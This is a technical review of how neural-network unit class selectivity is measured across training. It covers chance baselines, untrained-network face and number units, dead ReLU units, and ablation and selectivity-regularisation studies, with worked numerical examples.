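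The usual safeguard against false onset dates is to require a unit to cross the threshold at several consecutive checkpoints. The onset is the first checkpoint of that run, and the preferred class should stay the same throughout it. With a 5% false-crossing rate and independent checkpoints, the probability that a unit crosses by chance at three particular checkpoints in a row is 0.000125. A run of three can start at 18 of 20 checkpoints, so requiring one reduces the chance that a unit gets a false onset from 64% to about 0.2%.

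This rule misses selectivity that lasts for only one or two checkpoints. When checkpoints are logarithmically spaced, a run of three covers a few steps early in training and many thousands later. The rule also filters out less chance selectivity than calculated if units that are selective by chance at one checkpoint tend to stay selective at the next.

One way to measure the dating rule's false-alarm rate is to keep each shuffle of the labels fixed across all checkpoints, compute a full selectivity curve from each shuffle, and apply the rule to each curve. The false-alarm rate is the share of shuffled curves that produce an onset, and it accounts for the dependence between checkpoints.

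### Choosing units at the end and tracing them back

If you pick the most selective units in the finished network and plot their selectivity over training, it will almost always appear to rise, even if the layer isn't changing.

If 100 of a layer's 1,000 units are selective at each checkpoint, with a new random set each time, the layer's selective share is always 10%. Of the 100 units selective at the final checkpoint, about 10 were selective at each earlier one. Tracking those 100 units therefore shows a selective share that stays near 10% and then jumps to 100% at the end, as if training had suddenly produced selectivity. Tracking the 100 units selective at the first checkpoint shows the reverse, a drop from 100% to about 10%.

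Measurement noise has the same effect on a smaller scale. Units with the highest SI at the last checkpoint score high partly because of noise in that measurement, which makes their earlier values look lower by comparison. Choosing the units using one half of the probe images and plotting their curves using the other half removes this part of the bias, but not the part caused by real turnover.

Turnover can be very large. Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, followed units forward through training. They trained a network that could already recognise objects to name the number of dots in an image, from one to nine. Accuracy rose from 13.1% (chance is 11%) to 77.0% after one epoch and 99.6% after 50.

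Before the dot training, some units already responded selectively to particular numbers. In the highest of the network's four layers, only 2.9% of these units kept their preferred number through training, while about 80% lost their selectivity and 17% switched to another number. If the roughly 20% that were still selective had been randomly reassigned among nine equally common numbers, about 2.2% of the original units would have kept their preference. The observed 2.9% is barely above that chance level. In the lowest layer, 14.5% kept their preferred number, compared with about 4% expected by chance under the same calculation.

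In every layer, more than half of the units that were selective at a given epoch had not kept a preference from before the dot training and did not keep their new one to the end. This turnover continued after accuracy had levelled off. When Mistry and colleagues removed the top-layer units that had kept their original preference, accuracy didn't fall, and with only those units left, it was 25%.

Anyone who had traced the final set of number units backwards would have missed the transient ones altogether.

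### Face units in untrained networks

Selectivity at step 0 has sources besides chance in a finite set of images. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and tested its last convolutional layer, conv5, on greyscale images of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They used 200 images per category and matched the categories for brightness, contrast, object size and position.

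Each position in a feature map counted as a separate unit, so conv5 had 43,264 units instead of 256 averaged channels. A unit was face-selective if its response to faces was significantly higher (p < 0.001) than its response to every other category. Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 units met this criterion, with a standard deviation of 63.

Baek and colleagues did not correct for the number of units. A unit without class information would pass one such comparison about once in a thousand times, and half of those passes would be in the wrong direction. Chance therefore accounts for at most about 22 of the 43,264 units, far fewer than 250. Units that apply the same filter at overlapping positions are not independent, which makes the count vary more from network to network but doesn't raise its average.

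Only 0.008% of the units in the first convolutional layer and 0.047% in the second were face-selective, no more than chance would produce. The share rose to 0.49% in the third layer and 0.58% in the fifth.

The selectivity also does not depend on the particular faces used to identify the units. The same units responded more strongly to faces than to other things in four new sets of face images, including photographs from another collection and computer-generated faces. Scrambled faces, and images that kept the texture of a face without its layout, produced weaker responses. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell faces from other objects using only the activations of the face-selective units. They used separate images to choose the units, train the classifier and test it. The classifier did nearly as well as one that used all 43,264 units.

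An earlier version of the 2021 study, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020), made its "untrained" network by randomly permuting AlexNet's weights. If the weights come from a trained network, permuting them destroys their arrangement but keeps the mix of large and small values that training produced, so the result is a poor substitute for the network at step 0. The 2021 study drew new weights from a standard random distribution.

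### The dispute over number units

Number selectivity has been more disputed. In 2019, Khaled Nasr and colleagues reported that a network trained only to recognise objects had units tuned to the number of dots in an image. They tested 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer on 336 images, with seven images for each combination of 16 numbers and three display styles. Two of the styles controlled for features such as total dot area and the overall outline of the group. A unit counted as number-selective if number had a significant effect on its response (p < 0.01) but style and the interaction between style and number did not. 9.6% of the units met this criterion.

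Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, applied the same test to the same architecture with random weights and found that 12.8% of units were selective. When they increased the number of images, the share of selective units in the trained network fell to about 2% with 20 images per combination and to zero with 80. The share in the untrained network shrank in the same way. They concluded that the number units were an artefact of too small a sample.

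The untrained network undermines the idea that training on objects created the units, but the argument from sample size is weaker. About 1% of units with no number information will pass a test at p < 0.01 (somewhat more if skewed activations violate the test's assumptions), whether the test uses seven images or eighty. A small sample alone therefore doesn't explain a pass rate of 9.6%.

The selection criterion could also explain the decline. A unit qualifies only if style has no significant effect, and with enough images even a tiny effect becomes significant. Adding images therefore disqualifies units that respond strongly to number and very slightly to style.

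One of Zhang and Wu's results fits this reading. They trained a network to name the number of dots and tested it on images in which dot size varied 50% more than in training. It still chose the right number from 16 options 64.2% of the time, so its units must have carried much information about number. Yet the share of number-selective units again fell to zero, this time at 100 images per combination.

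A later study by two of the original researchers, Nasr and Nieder's *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (2021), also used more images and found no such collapse. They showed their network 600 images with zero to four dots, about 40 per combination of number and style. Of the network's 37,632 units, 16.91% were number-selective before any training and 10.47% were after training on objects.

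The untrained units' preferences clustered at the ends of the range, and about a third preferred images with no dots, compared with a fifth after training. Their responses were also far more erratic. The average standard error of a normalised response was 0.35 before training and 0.043 after. The higher count at step 0 may partly be an artefact of the test, because erratic responses make an effect of style harder to detect.

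Some units in a network with random weights respond most to three dots. KAIST's *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021) describes another study from Baek's university, in which Gwangsu Kim and colleagues traced such units to simpler ones in earlier layers. Some of these simpler units respond more as the number of dots increases, and others respond less. A unit that happens to combine both kinds can respond most to a number in between. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* interprets the result as a sign that repeated convolution and pooling can even out differences in continuous features such as dot size, leaving number as the main thing that varies.

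### Luck and image statistics

These untrained networks haven't been trained to distinguish classes, but the images they process differ by class. Faces share a layout, and flowers tend to have a centre with petals around it. A random filter responds a little more to some layouts than to others, and the next layer combines hundreds of these small differences at random. By chance, a few units end up responding more to one class than to the others.

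A small difference in input can become a large difference in SI. Suppose a unit's mean response is 1.1 for faces and 1.0 for everything else, so its SI is 0.05. If a later unit receives the same signal minus a constant 0.9, its means are 0.2 and 0.1 (provided the result isn't negative for any image), and its SI is 0.33. SI rises because the subtraction removes most of the response shared by both classes but leaves the difference between the means unchanged.

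*Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks* (Pehlevan and Sompolinsky, 2014) describes a similar effect in a model of randomly connected brain cells. Inhibition within the network cancels the mean input and strong connections amplify the variation, so cells can be highly selective even when their total input barely differs between stimuli. The model's input layer was already selective, and its network had feedback loops that an image classifier lacks, so the comparison with AlexNet is loose.

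Selective units in an untrained network are spread unevenly across classes, whereas luck alone would give every class about the same number. Baek and colleagues tested random AlexNets on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found selective units for just 39 of them. Classes whose images formed tighter clusters in conv5 had more selective units, with a correlation of 0.59. Zhou, Chen and Wang (2022), in *Recognition ability of untrained neural networks to symbolic numbers*, found a similar imbalance in a two-layer network of randomly weighted units that communicate in pulses. More than half of the units preferred the handwritten digits 0 and 5, while an even spread would give those two digits a fifth of the units.

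Adding probe images also separates the two sources, because selectivity from luck falls towards zero while selectivity from image statistics settles at a positive value. With 1,000 classes and c = 1, going from 50 to 200 images per class lowers the floor from luck from 0.19 to 0.10. With very large probe sets, almost every unit in a random network will have significantly different responses to some pair of classes, so the size of the difference becomes more informative than its p-value.

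### What to subtract from a trained unit

A permuted-label baseline shows how selective a unit would be if its activations were unrelated to the classes, while an untrained network shows how much selectivity the images and architecture produce without learning. A unit that is more selective than its permuted-label baseline at step 20,000 may have been just as selective at step 0, so exceeding that baseline isn't evidence that training changed the unit's selectivity.

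*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the entire analysis on many networks with fresh random weights and comparing the real result with theirs. It argues that fully resetting the weights rules out explanations that merely reflect random computation. For selectivity, this comparison works for layer-level statistics, such as the share of units whose SI exceeds 0.5. It doesn't work for an individual unit, because unit 17 in one random network doesn't correspond to unit 17 in another. With 19 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20 = 0.05, and with 99 it is 0.01.

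Comparison with random networks alone is not enough either, because a trained network can differ from them without being more class-selective. If training makes units fire less often, their SI rises for the reason given earlier, and the layer will have a higher SI than every random network. The test then shows that the network has changed, but not that its units have learned classes.

Comparing each SI with its own floor avoids this mistake. Here is an invented unit, measured on 1,000 classes of 50 images:

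| | Step 0 | Step 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| SI with shuffled labels | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Difference | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The SI nearly doubles, but the floor rises by more, so the unit ends up closer to its floor than it was at step 0. Subtracting the floor is crude because the index is compressed near 1, so a difference of 0.02 doesn't mean the same thing at 0.4 as at 0.9, but it is enough to show that the rise in this unit's curve is not evidence of learning.

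A single untrained network is an unreliable baseline for a count of selective units. Randomly initialized AlexNets have a mean of 250 face units with a standard deviation of 63, so two of them can easily differ by 60 or more. Averaging ten networks reduces the standard error of the mean to about 20.

Training can also reduce the number of units selective for a class. Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet with an added class of faces. The trained network had fewer face units than the untrained one, but they were more selective, and a classifier that used them detected faces better. After training on ordinary ImageNet, which contains faces but has no face class, average face selectivity fell below its untrained level. A count of face units would therefore have gone down in both cases, even though the network became better at detecting faces in the first.

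## Counting dead units during training

As a unit fires on fewer images, its selectivity index (SI) tends to rise, even if it carries no class information. If it stops firing altogether, its SI drops to zero. A unit that outputs zero for every input and stays that way is dead. In some networks nearly a third of the units stop firing, enough to change a layer's average SI even if the other units don't change.

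### How a unit dies and revives

ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and that slope determines whether an image can change the unit's weights. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, write the update for a single unit as

w_new = w + η (d − f(y)) f′(y) x

where w is the list of incoming weights, x the inputs, y their weighted sum plus a constant, f the ReLU, f′ its slope, d the target output and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. If y is negative for an image, f′(y) is zero and the image leaves the weights as they were. If y is negative for every image, no image can change them. Only side effects of the training method still can, such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, or momentum left over from earlier steps.

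*How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (2025) points out that a dead unit also blocks the gradient, which determines the direction each weight moves, from passing back through it to the units that feed it. Those earlier units keep learning through the live units in the same layer as the dead unit.

A dead unit can revive if the layers before it keep learning. Suppose the unit has a single input with a weight of 1 and a constant of −2, and the input ranges from 0 to 1.5. The sum is never above −0.5, so the unit is silent. If the earlier layer changes so that its output reaches 2.5, the sum reaches 0.5 on some images, the unit fires and its weights can change again. Units in the first layer of an image classifier can't revive this way, because their inputs are pixels, which training doesn't change.

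A unit that rarely fires is alive but learns slowly. In Douglas and Yu's simplified model of one unit, most of the error shrinks by a factor of about 1 − ηp per step near the end of learning, where η is the learning rate and p is the share of inputs that activate the unit. A unit that fires on 5% of inputs therefore needs about ten times as many steps as one that fires on 50%. They measured p in several image classifiers during training on CIFAR-10. In VGG-9, a nine-layer network, p fell in every layer and ended below 0.5.

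Some units are silent from the start. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) estimates how many in sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite another network's activations as a combination of many features, with only a few active at once. With random weights and ReLU, the silent share is about

Φ(−C/γ)

where γ is the length of the average input divided by the length of the list of standard deviations, Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve below z, and C reflects how far the most favourable input can lift a unit above its average. If the variation is normal and there are 10,000 independent inputs, C is about 3.85. The silent share is then under 0.01% for γ = 1 but 22% for γ = 5. With a million inputs, C is 4.86 and the 22% drops to 17%, although the network is the same.

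A large average input pushes some units far below zero on every example, which can leave them dead. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) reports that subtracting the average input in sparse autoencoders trained on the language model GPT-2 reduced dead units from 40.7% to 0.5% at one learning rate.

### Three definitions

*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) defines a unit as inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and dead if it becomes inactive and stays that way. A convolutional channel is inactive only if it outputs zero at every position of every image. A unit that becomes inactive at step 5,000 counts as dead only if it is still inactive at the end of training. If a unit has only just become inactive at the last checkpoint, we can't tell whether it would have revived with more training.

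Running the whole training set through the network at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so Dufort-Labbé and colleagues usually counted dead units using 512 training images, or 2,048 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the counts from 512 images closely followed those from the full set.

A second definition uses one batch, the group of inputs that a network processes in one step. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, counted the units that stayed at zero over 8,192 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. They avoid calling these units dead early in training because some start firing later.

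Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare each unit with its layer. A unit's score is its average absolute activation divided by the average of that quantity over all units in the layer. The unit is τ-dormant if its score is at most τ. With τ = 0 this means silent on every input, and with τ = 0.1 it means no more than a tenth as active as the average unit. (The paper says that the scores in a layer sum to 1, but under its own formula they average 1.)

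Because the score is relative to the layer average, a unit can become dormant without any change in its own activation. Suppose each of the 100 units in a layer has an average activation of 1, and then one unit grows to 1,000 while the others stay the same. The layer average rises to about 11, and the other 99 units all become dormant at τ = 0.1. But if every unit's activation shrinks by the same factor, the scores don't change, so no more units become dormant.

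A worse problem for anyone studying selectivity is that the score can label an excellent class detector dormant. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, a unit that outputs 1 for every image of one class and 0 for all others has an average activation of 0.001. If the other units output 1 on half the images and 0 on the rest, its score is about 0.002, far below the 0.1 threshold, so a researcher who excluded dormant units would discard it.

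A low share of active units per input doesn't mean that units are dead. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) added a penalty on activations to language models with ReLU and brought more than 99% of the activations to zero with almost no loss of performance. Every unit in such a model could still be alive, with each firing on less than 1% of tokens.

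### Rare units look dead in small samples

A unit that fires on a share p of inputs has a (1 − p)^N probability of not firing on any of N independent inputs. For example, a unit that fires on 1 token in 10,000 has a 44% probability of not firing on any of 8,192 tokens.

| Firing rate | 512 inputs | 8,192 inputs | 50,000 inputs | 1,000,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 0.03% | about 0 | about 0 |
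| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 44% | 0.7% | about 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 92% | 61% | 0.005% |

Ruling out a firing rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 inputs on which the unit never fires. The 512 images that Dufort-Labbé and colleagues used provide more than 512 tests of each channel, because a channel can fire at any position in an image. A unit in a language model is tested only once per token.

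Tokens in real text aren't independent. Suppose a unit responds to a topic that appears in 1 of every 100 texts, and fires on five of the 512 tokens in each such text. It fires on about 1 in 10,000 tokens overall. But a batch of 8,192 tokens has only 16 texts, and the probability that none of them is on the topic is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%.

Counting on fresh batches also produces false deaths and revivals. A unit with a 44% chance of being silent on any given batch has a 49% chance of appearing to change state between two counts, even if its weights are frozen. A fixed probe set avoids these false changes, though it can miss the same rarely active unit at every checkpoint.

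Another way to avoid counting rarely active units as dead is to observe them for longer. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a unit as dead if its largest absolute activation stays at or below a small threshold over a window of 10,000 training steps, which covers 10 to 50 million tokens. The paper also logs counts from single batches but describes them as noisy because they often mark rare features as dead. Long windows make it harder to date a unit's death precisely, because a unit that fires at the first step of a window and then dies still counts as alive for the other 9,999 steps.

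### 30% of units silent in a ReLU transformer

Wild and Anderson trained a language model with six layers, each with 32,768 ReLU units, for a million steps. By step 50,000, about 30% of the units were silent over a batch. The total was about the same at the end of training, but the layers differed enormously:

| Layer | Silent in the first batch | Silent at first, active at the end | Active at first, silent at the end | Silent at the end |
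|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0% | 0.05% | 83.8% | 86.8% |
| Second | 6.8% | 1.7% | 15.6% | 20.7% |
| Third | 9.1% | 2.6% | 22.5% | 29.0% |
| Fourth | 11.0% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 26.9% |
| Fifth | 11.8% | 8.5% | 10.6% | 13.9% |
| Sixth | 12.5% | 12.2% | 3.8% | 4.4% |

Nearly all the initially silent units in the sixth layer were active at the end of training, compared with hardly any in the first layer. One would expect this if changes in earlier layers revive units, since the sixth layer has the most layers beneath it. Wild and Anderson suggest another explanation, that the later layers learn features for which extra units are more useful.

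Sampling probably accounts for some of the silence in the later layers. In the fifth layer, 49% of units were silent over an average text of 512 tokens but only 14% were silent over the batch of 16 texts, so more units would probably activate in a larger batch. In the first layer, the share fell only from 88% to 87%, so its silent units are much more likely to be dead.

To test whether the silent units mattered, Wild and Anderson identified the units that were silent on one batch at step 50,000 and forced them to zero for the rest of training. They found no statistical difference in accuracy. When they masked the same share of units at random, performance collapsed.

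The random control shows that the network needs its active units, but it is a weak comparison because most of the units it masks are active. Masking the least active live units would be a stricter test. Removing a unit that fires on 1 token in 100,000 might also hurt too few predictions to noticeably change average accuracy. So the result justifies removing the silent units to save computation but doesn't prove that every one was dead.

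Sokar and colleagues removed dormant units from game-playing agents during training without affecting performance, and Dufort-Labbé and colleagues did the same with dead channels in image classifiers.

Wild and Anderson argue that units don't go silent by accident, such as when one unlucky batch pushes a unit below zero. They point out that few units went silent in the first 8,000 steps, when they say the learning rate was highest, and that many did afterward. This timing is weak evidence against accidents, because their learning rate fell along a cosine curve, which is nearly flat at first. If the decline was spread over the full million steps, the rate at step 50,000 was still above 99% of its peak.

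### Learning rate, noise and regularization

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues followed the 3,904 convolutional channels of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, as it trained on CIFAR-10. The number of inactive channels jumped early in training, then fluctuated a little and levelled off. Higher learning rates and smaller batches each increased the number of dead units.

They attribute this to an asymmetry. Each batch is a random sample, so each step contains noise that moves a live unit's weights about. If the noise carries the unit into the silent region, its gradient disappears and the noise disappears with it, so nothing pushes the unit back out. In their simplest model, a unit starts at a distance w₀ from the boundary, moves at random and stops for good when it touches it. The probability that it is still alive after t steps is

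erf(w₀ / √(2ηt))

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. If w₀ equals √(ηt), the unit has a 68% chance of survival. At four times the learning rate it has only 38%. The model predicts that every unit dies eventually, which doesn't happen in practice, because the gradients shrink for all units once the network fits its training data.

An experiment on handwritten digits supports this explanation. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues trained a small network using only the noisy part of each update, and about as many units died as in ordinary training. Far fewer units died when they added artificial noise to every unit than when they added it only to live units, because noise that reaches a dead unit can revive it.

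Regularization, a penalty that keeps weights small, also raised the number of dead units. This can happen in a network with batch normalization, which standardises a unit's input, multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Suppose the standardised input ranges from −4 to 4 and the offset is −0.5. With a scale of 1, the result reaches 3.5. If the penalty shrinks the scale to 0.1, the result never exceeds −0.1, so the unit never activates.

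The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects whether dead units revive. With Adam, more than 99% of the units that died never revived, while with momentum-based gradient descent, about 75% were still dead at the end of training. Most revivals came when the researchers lowered the learning rate, and most of the revived units soon died again. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues suspect that more units die with Adam because it divides each step by the typical size of a weight's recent gradients, so a few noisier gradients can cause a very large step in a weight whose gradients are usually tiny.

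The learning rate doesn't have the same effect in every layer. In Wild and Anderson's transformer, the share of silent units rose from 23% to 30% as the peak learning rate went from 0.001 to 0.003, and stayed at 30% at 0.005. In the third layer, however, the number of silent units fell with each increase.

Sokar and colleagues found that dormant units became less common during training on CIFAR-10 when the labels stayed fixed. When they periodically reshuffled the labels, the number of dormant units jumped at each reshuffle. The number also rose steadily in agents learning Atari games, whose training targets keep changing because they depend on the agent's own estimates. The decrease with fixed labels conflicts with the increase Dufort-Labbé and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10. The two groups used different training setups and cutoffs, so neither trend is a general rule for image classifiers.

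Both groups measured persistence with the overlap coefficient, the number of units in both of two sets divided by the size of the smaller set. This measure can miss revivals. If 100 units were silent earlier and only 20 of those are silent now, with no new ones, the overlap is 20/20 = 1, although 80 have revived. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses a better measure, the recovery rate, which is the number of revived units divided by the number dead in the previous window, or 0.8 in this example.

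Dead units also occur in recent language models. *Aurora* (2026) examined the 524,288 units in the feedforward layers of Rnj-1 and found many dead in the early layers but fewer than 0.1% in each layer after the tenth. In another model, Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the 8,192 units in the first layer were dead. The paper identifies dead units using thresholds tuned to its own experiments instead of exact zeros, but which units it counted as dead in Rnj-1 hardly depended on the text, since 99.8% of them were dead on all four datasets. These counts don't compare checkpoints, so they don't show when the units died.

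### Dead units in selectivity curves

Because a dead unit has an SI of 0, dead units lower a layer's average SI. If 100 units each have an SI of 0.40 and 20 die, the average falls to 0.32, even though the other 80 have not changed. The curve then looks as if the layer were becoming less selective.

Leaving out the dead units doesn't fully solve the problem, because the units that die may not be typical. Suppose half of a layer's 100 units have an SI of 0.2 and half have 0.6, and 20 of the less selective ones die:

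| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 100 units | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Average over live units | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Average over the 80 units alive at both checkpoints | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Every surviving unit has the same SI as before, but one average falls and another rises. Only the average over the surviving units shows that their SI hasn't changed.

A dying unit can also produce a convincing false curve on its way to zero. Here is an invented unit that carries no class information, on a probe set of 1,000 classes with 50 images each:

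| Checkpoint | Images that activate it (of 50,000) | SI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

At checkpoint 4, five images from five different classes activate the dying unit equally, so it is not a class detector. Its selectivity index (SI) makes it look like one that forms over four checkpoints and then suddenly vanishes. The SIs are just as high when the class labels are shuffled, so they are not evidence that the unit is class-selective.

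Dead units can also distort counts of preferred classes. When a unit's mean activation is zero for every class, common software picks the first class on the list as its preferred class. If many units die, that class seems to gain many new detectors.

A selectivity curve is much easier to interpret next to the number of live units, their firing rates, and the deaths and revivals since the previous checkpoint. Deaths and revivals need separate counts, because if 15 units die and 15 others revive, the number of live units doesn't change. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* recommends that researchers also state the counting rule, the inputs, the point in training and the offset, which measures how large the layer's average input is relative to its variation.

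The live-unit average can still include units that fire on only a few images and have an SI near 1. Requiring each unit to fire on a minimum number of images removes them, but that minimum shouldn't be higher than the number of images per class. With 50 images per class, a perfect class detector fires on exactly 50 of the 50,000 images, so a minimum of 100 would exclude it.

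## Networks trained with class selectivity suppressed or promoted

A unit can be alive and far more selective than chance allows, yet contribute nothing to the network's answers. Ablation tests for this by setting the unit's output to zero in the trained network and measuring how much worse the network performs. Ablation studies gave conflicting results, partly because trained networks often have spare units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore suppressed or promoted selectivity from the start of training to see whether a network needs selective units at all.

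### Removing units from finished networks

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from three trained networks: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They compared each unit's selectivity index (SI) with the rise in test loss, the error that training minimises. In the digit network, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to raise the loss less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

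Setting a unit to zero is one way to ablate it. When Morcos and colleagues instead fixed channels of CIFAR-10 networks at their average activation, accuracy fell more than it did with zeroing.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured how removing a single channel affected accuracy on each class. One channel in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Each class counts for 1/365 of overall accuracy, so those two losses together lower it by just 0.1 points. Removing another channel, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

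The drop in accuracy for the worst-hit class is the largest of 365 differences, so chance inflates it, as it does the SI. Suppose removing a unit changes the outcome for 4% of images, half for the better and half for the worse, regardless of class. With the 200 validation images per class that Zhou and colleagues had for scenes, the worst-hit class would still lose about 4 points. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes of 50 images each, it would lose about 9. For more than half of the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on some scene class by over 10 points, which is hard to explain by chance alone. Zhou and colleagues also removed random combinations of channels, and this hurt single classes less than removing individual channels did.

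In the same AlexNet, removing a more selective unit reduced accuracy more on the worst-hit class but less overall. Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict the worst-hit class from a unit's selectivity for every class. On units from two networks it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. Selectivity therefore helps predict which class a unit matters for, though it is a poor guide to how much the unit matters overall.

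### Removing many units together

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, removed units cumulatively, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked. They used fully connected networks for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, and averaged results over 50 random starts per setting (35 for CIFAR-10).

They ranked units by mutual information and by a selectivity measure of their own. It treats a unit as on when its activation is above zero and off otherwise, and compares how often it is on for one class with how often it is on overall:

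KL selectivity = max over classes y of Σₜ P(t | y) log [P(t | y) / P(t)]

where t is on or off. A unit that is on for one class in ten and never otherwise scores log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. A unit that is on for 60% of its preferred class and 15% of all images scores about 0.8 bits.

When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of a digit network together, removing those with the least mutual information did more damage than removing units at random. Low KL selectivity was a slightly better guide to which units could be removed, but not in every network. Ranking units within single layers gave much clearer results. In ReLU networks, removing the most informative or most selective units generally did more damage than random removal, and removing the least informative units did less.

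The two results are compatible because layers differ. First-layer units carry little class information individually, but everything later depends on them. Second-layer units carry more, and the network can spare many of them. Four invented units show how this reverses the trend:

| Unit | Layer | Selectivity | Accuracy lost if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 3 points |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 4 points |
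| C | 2 | 0.6 | 1 point |
| D | 2 | 0.7 | 2 points |

Within each layer, more selective units matter more, but across all four layers together, they matter less. This is Simpson's paradox, and Amjad and colleagues use it to reconcile their results with those of Morcos and colleagues. It can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also checked each layer separately and found no positive relationship between selectivity and importance in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Batch normalization may account for some of the difference, because those networks used it and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks that did.

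### Why redundancy hides a unit's importance

Suppose two units each output 2 for every waterfall and 0 for everything else, and the network recognises a waterfall when their sum exceeds 1. If either unit is removed, the sum for a waterfall is still 2, so the network still recognises every waterfall and each unit looks useless when tested alone, but removing both leaves the network unable to recognise waterfalls.

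Real layers can have a lot of such slack. Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the most informative units from the 500-unit fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network before it could no longer classify. But 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. In AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues found that removing five of the channels that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average. Removing ten lowered it by over 40 points, while removing random channels made almost no difference.

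Units can also matter only in combination. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two on-off units, where the class is 1 when only one of them is on and 0 otherwise. Together the units determine the class, even though each one alone is unrelated to it and has zero selectivity.

Removing a single unit sometimes has a clear effect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, others for only a few, and some not at all. But even a large effect doesn't show that the network had to learn that unit. The other units developed alongside it, and a network that never had a waterfall unit might have learned to recognise waterfalls some other way.

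### Adding selectivity to the training loss

Leavitt and Morcos got around this by changing what the network learns. The SI is differentiable, meaning that training can work out how a small change in each weight would alter it, so they added it to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α · μ_SI

Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability, and μ_SI is the network's average selectivity. Training minimises the total, so a negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and α = 0 is ordinary training.

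The average is taken in two stages, first over the U_l units in each layer l and then over the L layers:

μ_SI = (1/L) Σ_l (1/U_l) Σ_u SI_u

In a network with one layer of 64 units and one of 512, a plain average over units would give the wide layer 89% of the weight. Averaging within each layer and then across layers gives each layer half, so each unit in the narrow layer gets eight times the weight of a unit in the wide one. The average excludes the output layer.

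Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks with different seeds for each value of α, or five for ResNet-50. Their main network was ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 small training images each. They also trained ResNet-20 and a version of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. For each run, they took the epoch with the best validation accuracy and measured accuracy and SI on separate test images.

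| Network | Average SI at α = 0 | Reduction in SI | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.35 | 1.6-fold | +2.0 points |
| ResNet-18 | 0.35 | 3-fold | none detectable |
| ResNet-20 | 0.22 | 2.5-fold | none |
| ResNet-20 | 0.22 | about 20-fold | about −2 points |
| VGG-16 | 0.35 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG-16 | 0.35 | 10-fold | about −1 point |

ResNet-18 did best at α = −1, where its accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%, with 95% confidence intervals narrower than ±0.2 points. Its accuracy was higher than with ordinary training at every tested value from −0.1 to −2.5. ResNet-50 also gained more than a percentage point on Tiny ImageNet, but neither network improved on CIFAR-10.

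The gain doesn't prove that selectivity itself was limiting ResNet-18's accuracy. Many penalties improve accuracy by making it harder for a network to memorise its training images, and this one may do the same. The evidence that networks can do without most of their selectivity is stronger, because the result held in every network tested.

In an earlier version of the paper, Leavitt and Morcos also applied the penalty to only a few layers. Penalizing the first three layers improved ResNet-18 and did little or no harm to ResNet-20. Penalizing the last three improved ResNet-18 by less than half a point at best and made ResNet-20 worse. Selectivity therefore seems less necessary near the input than near the output.

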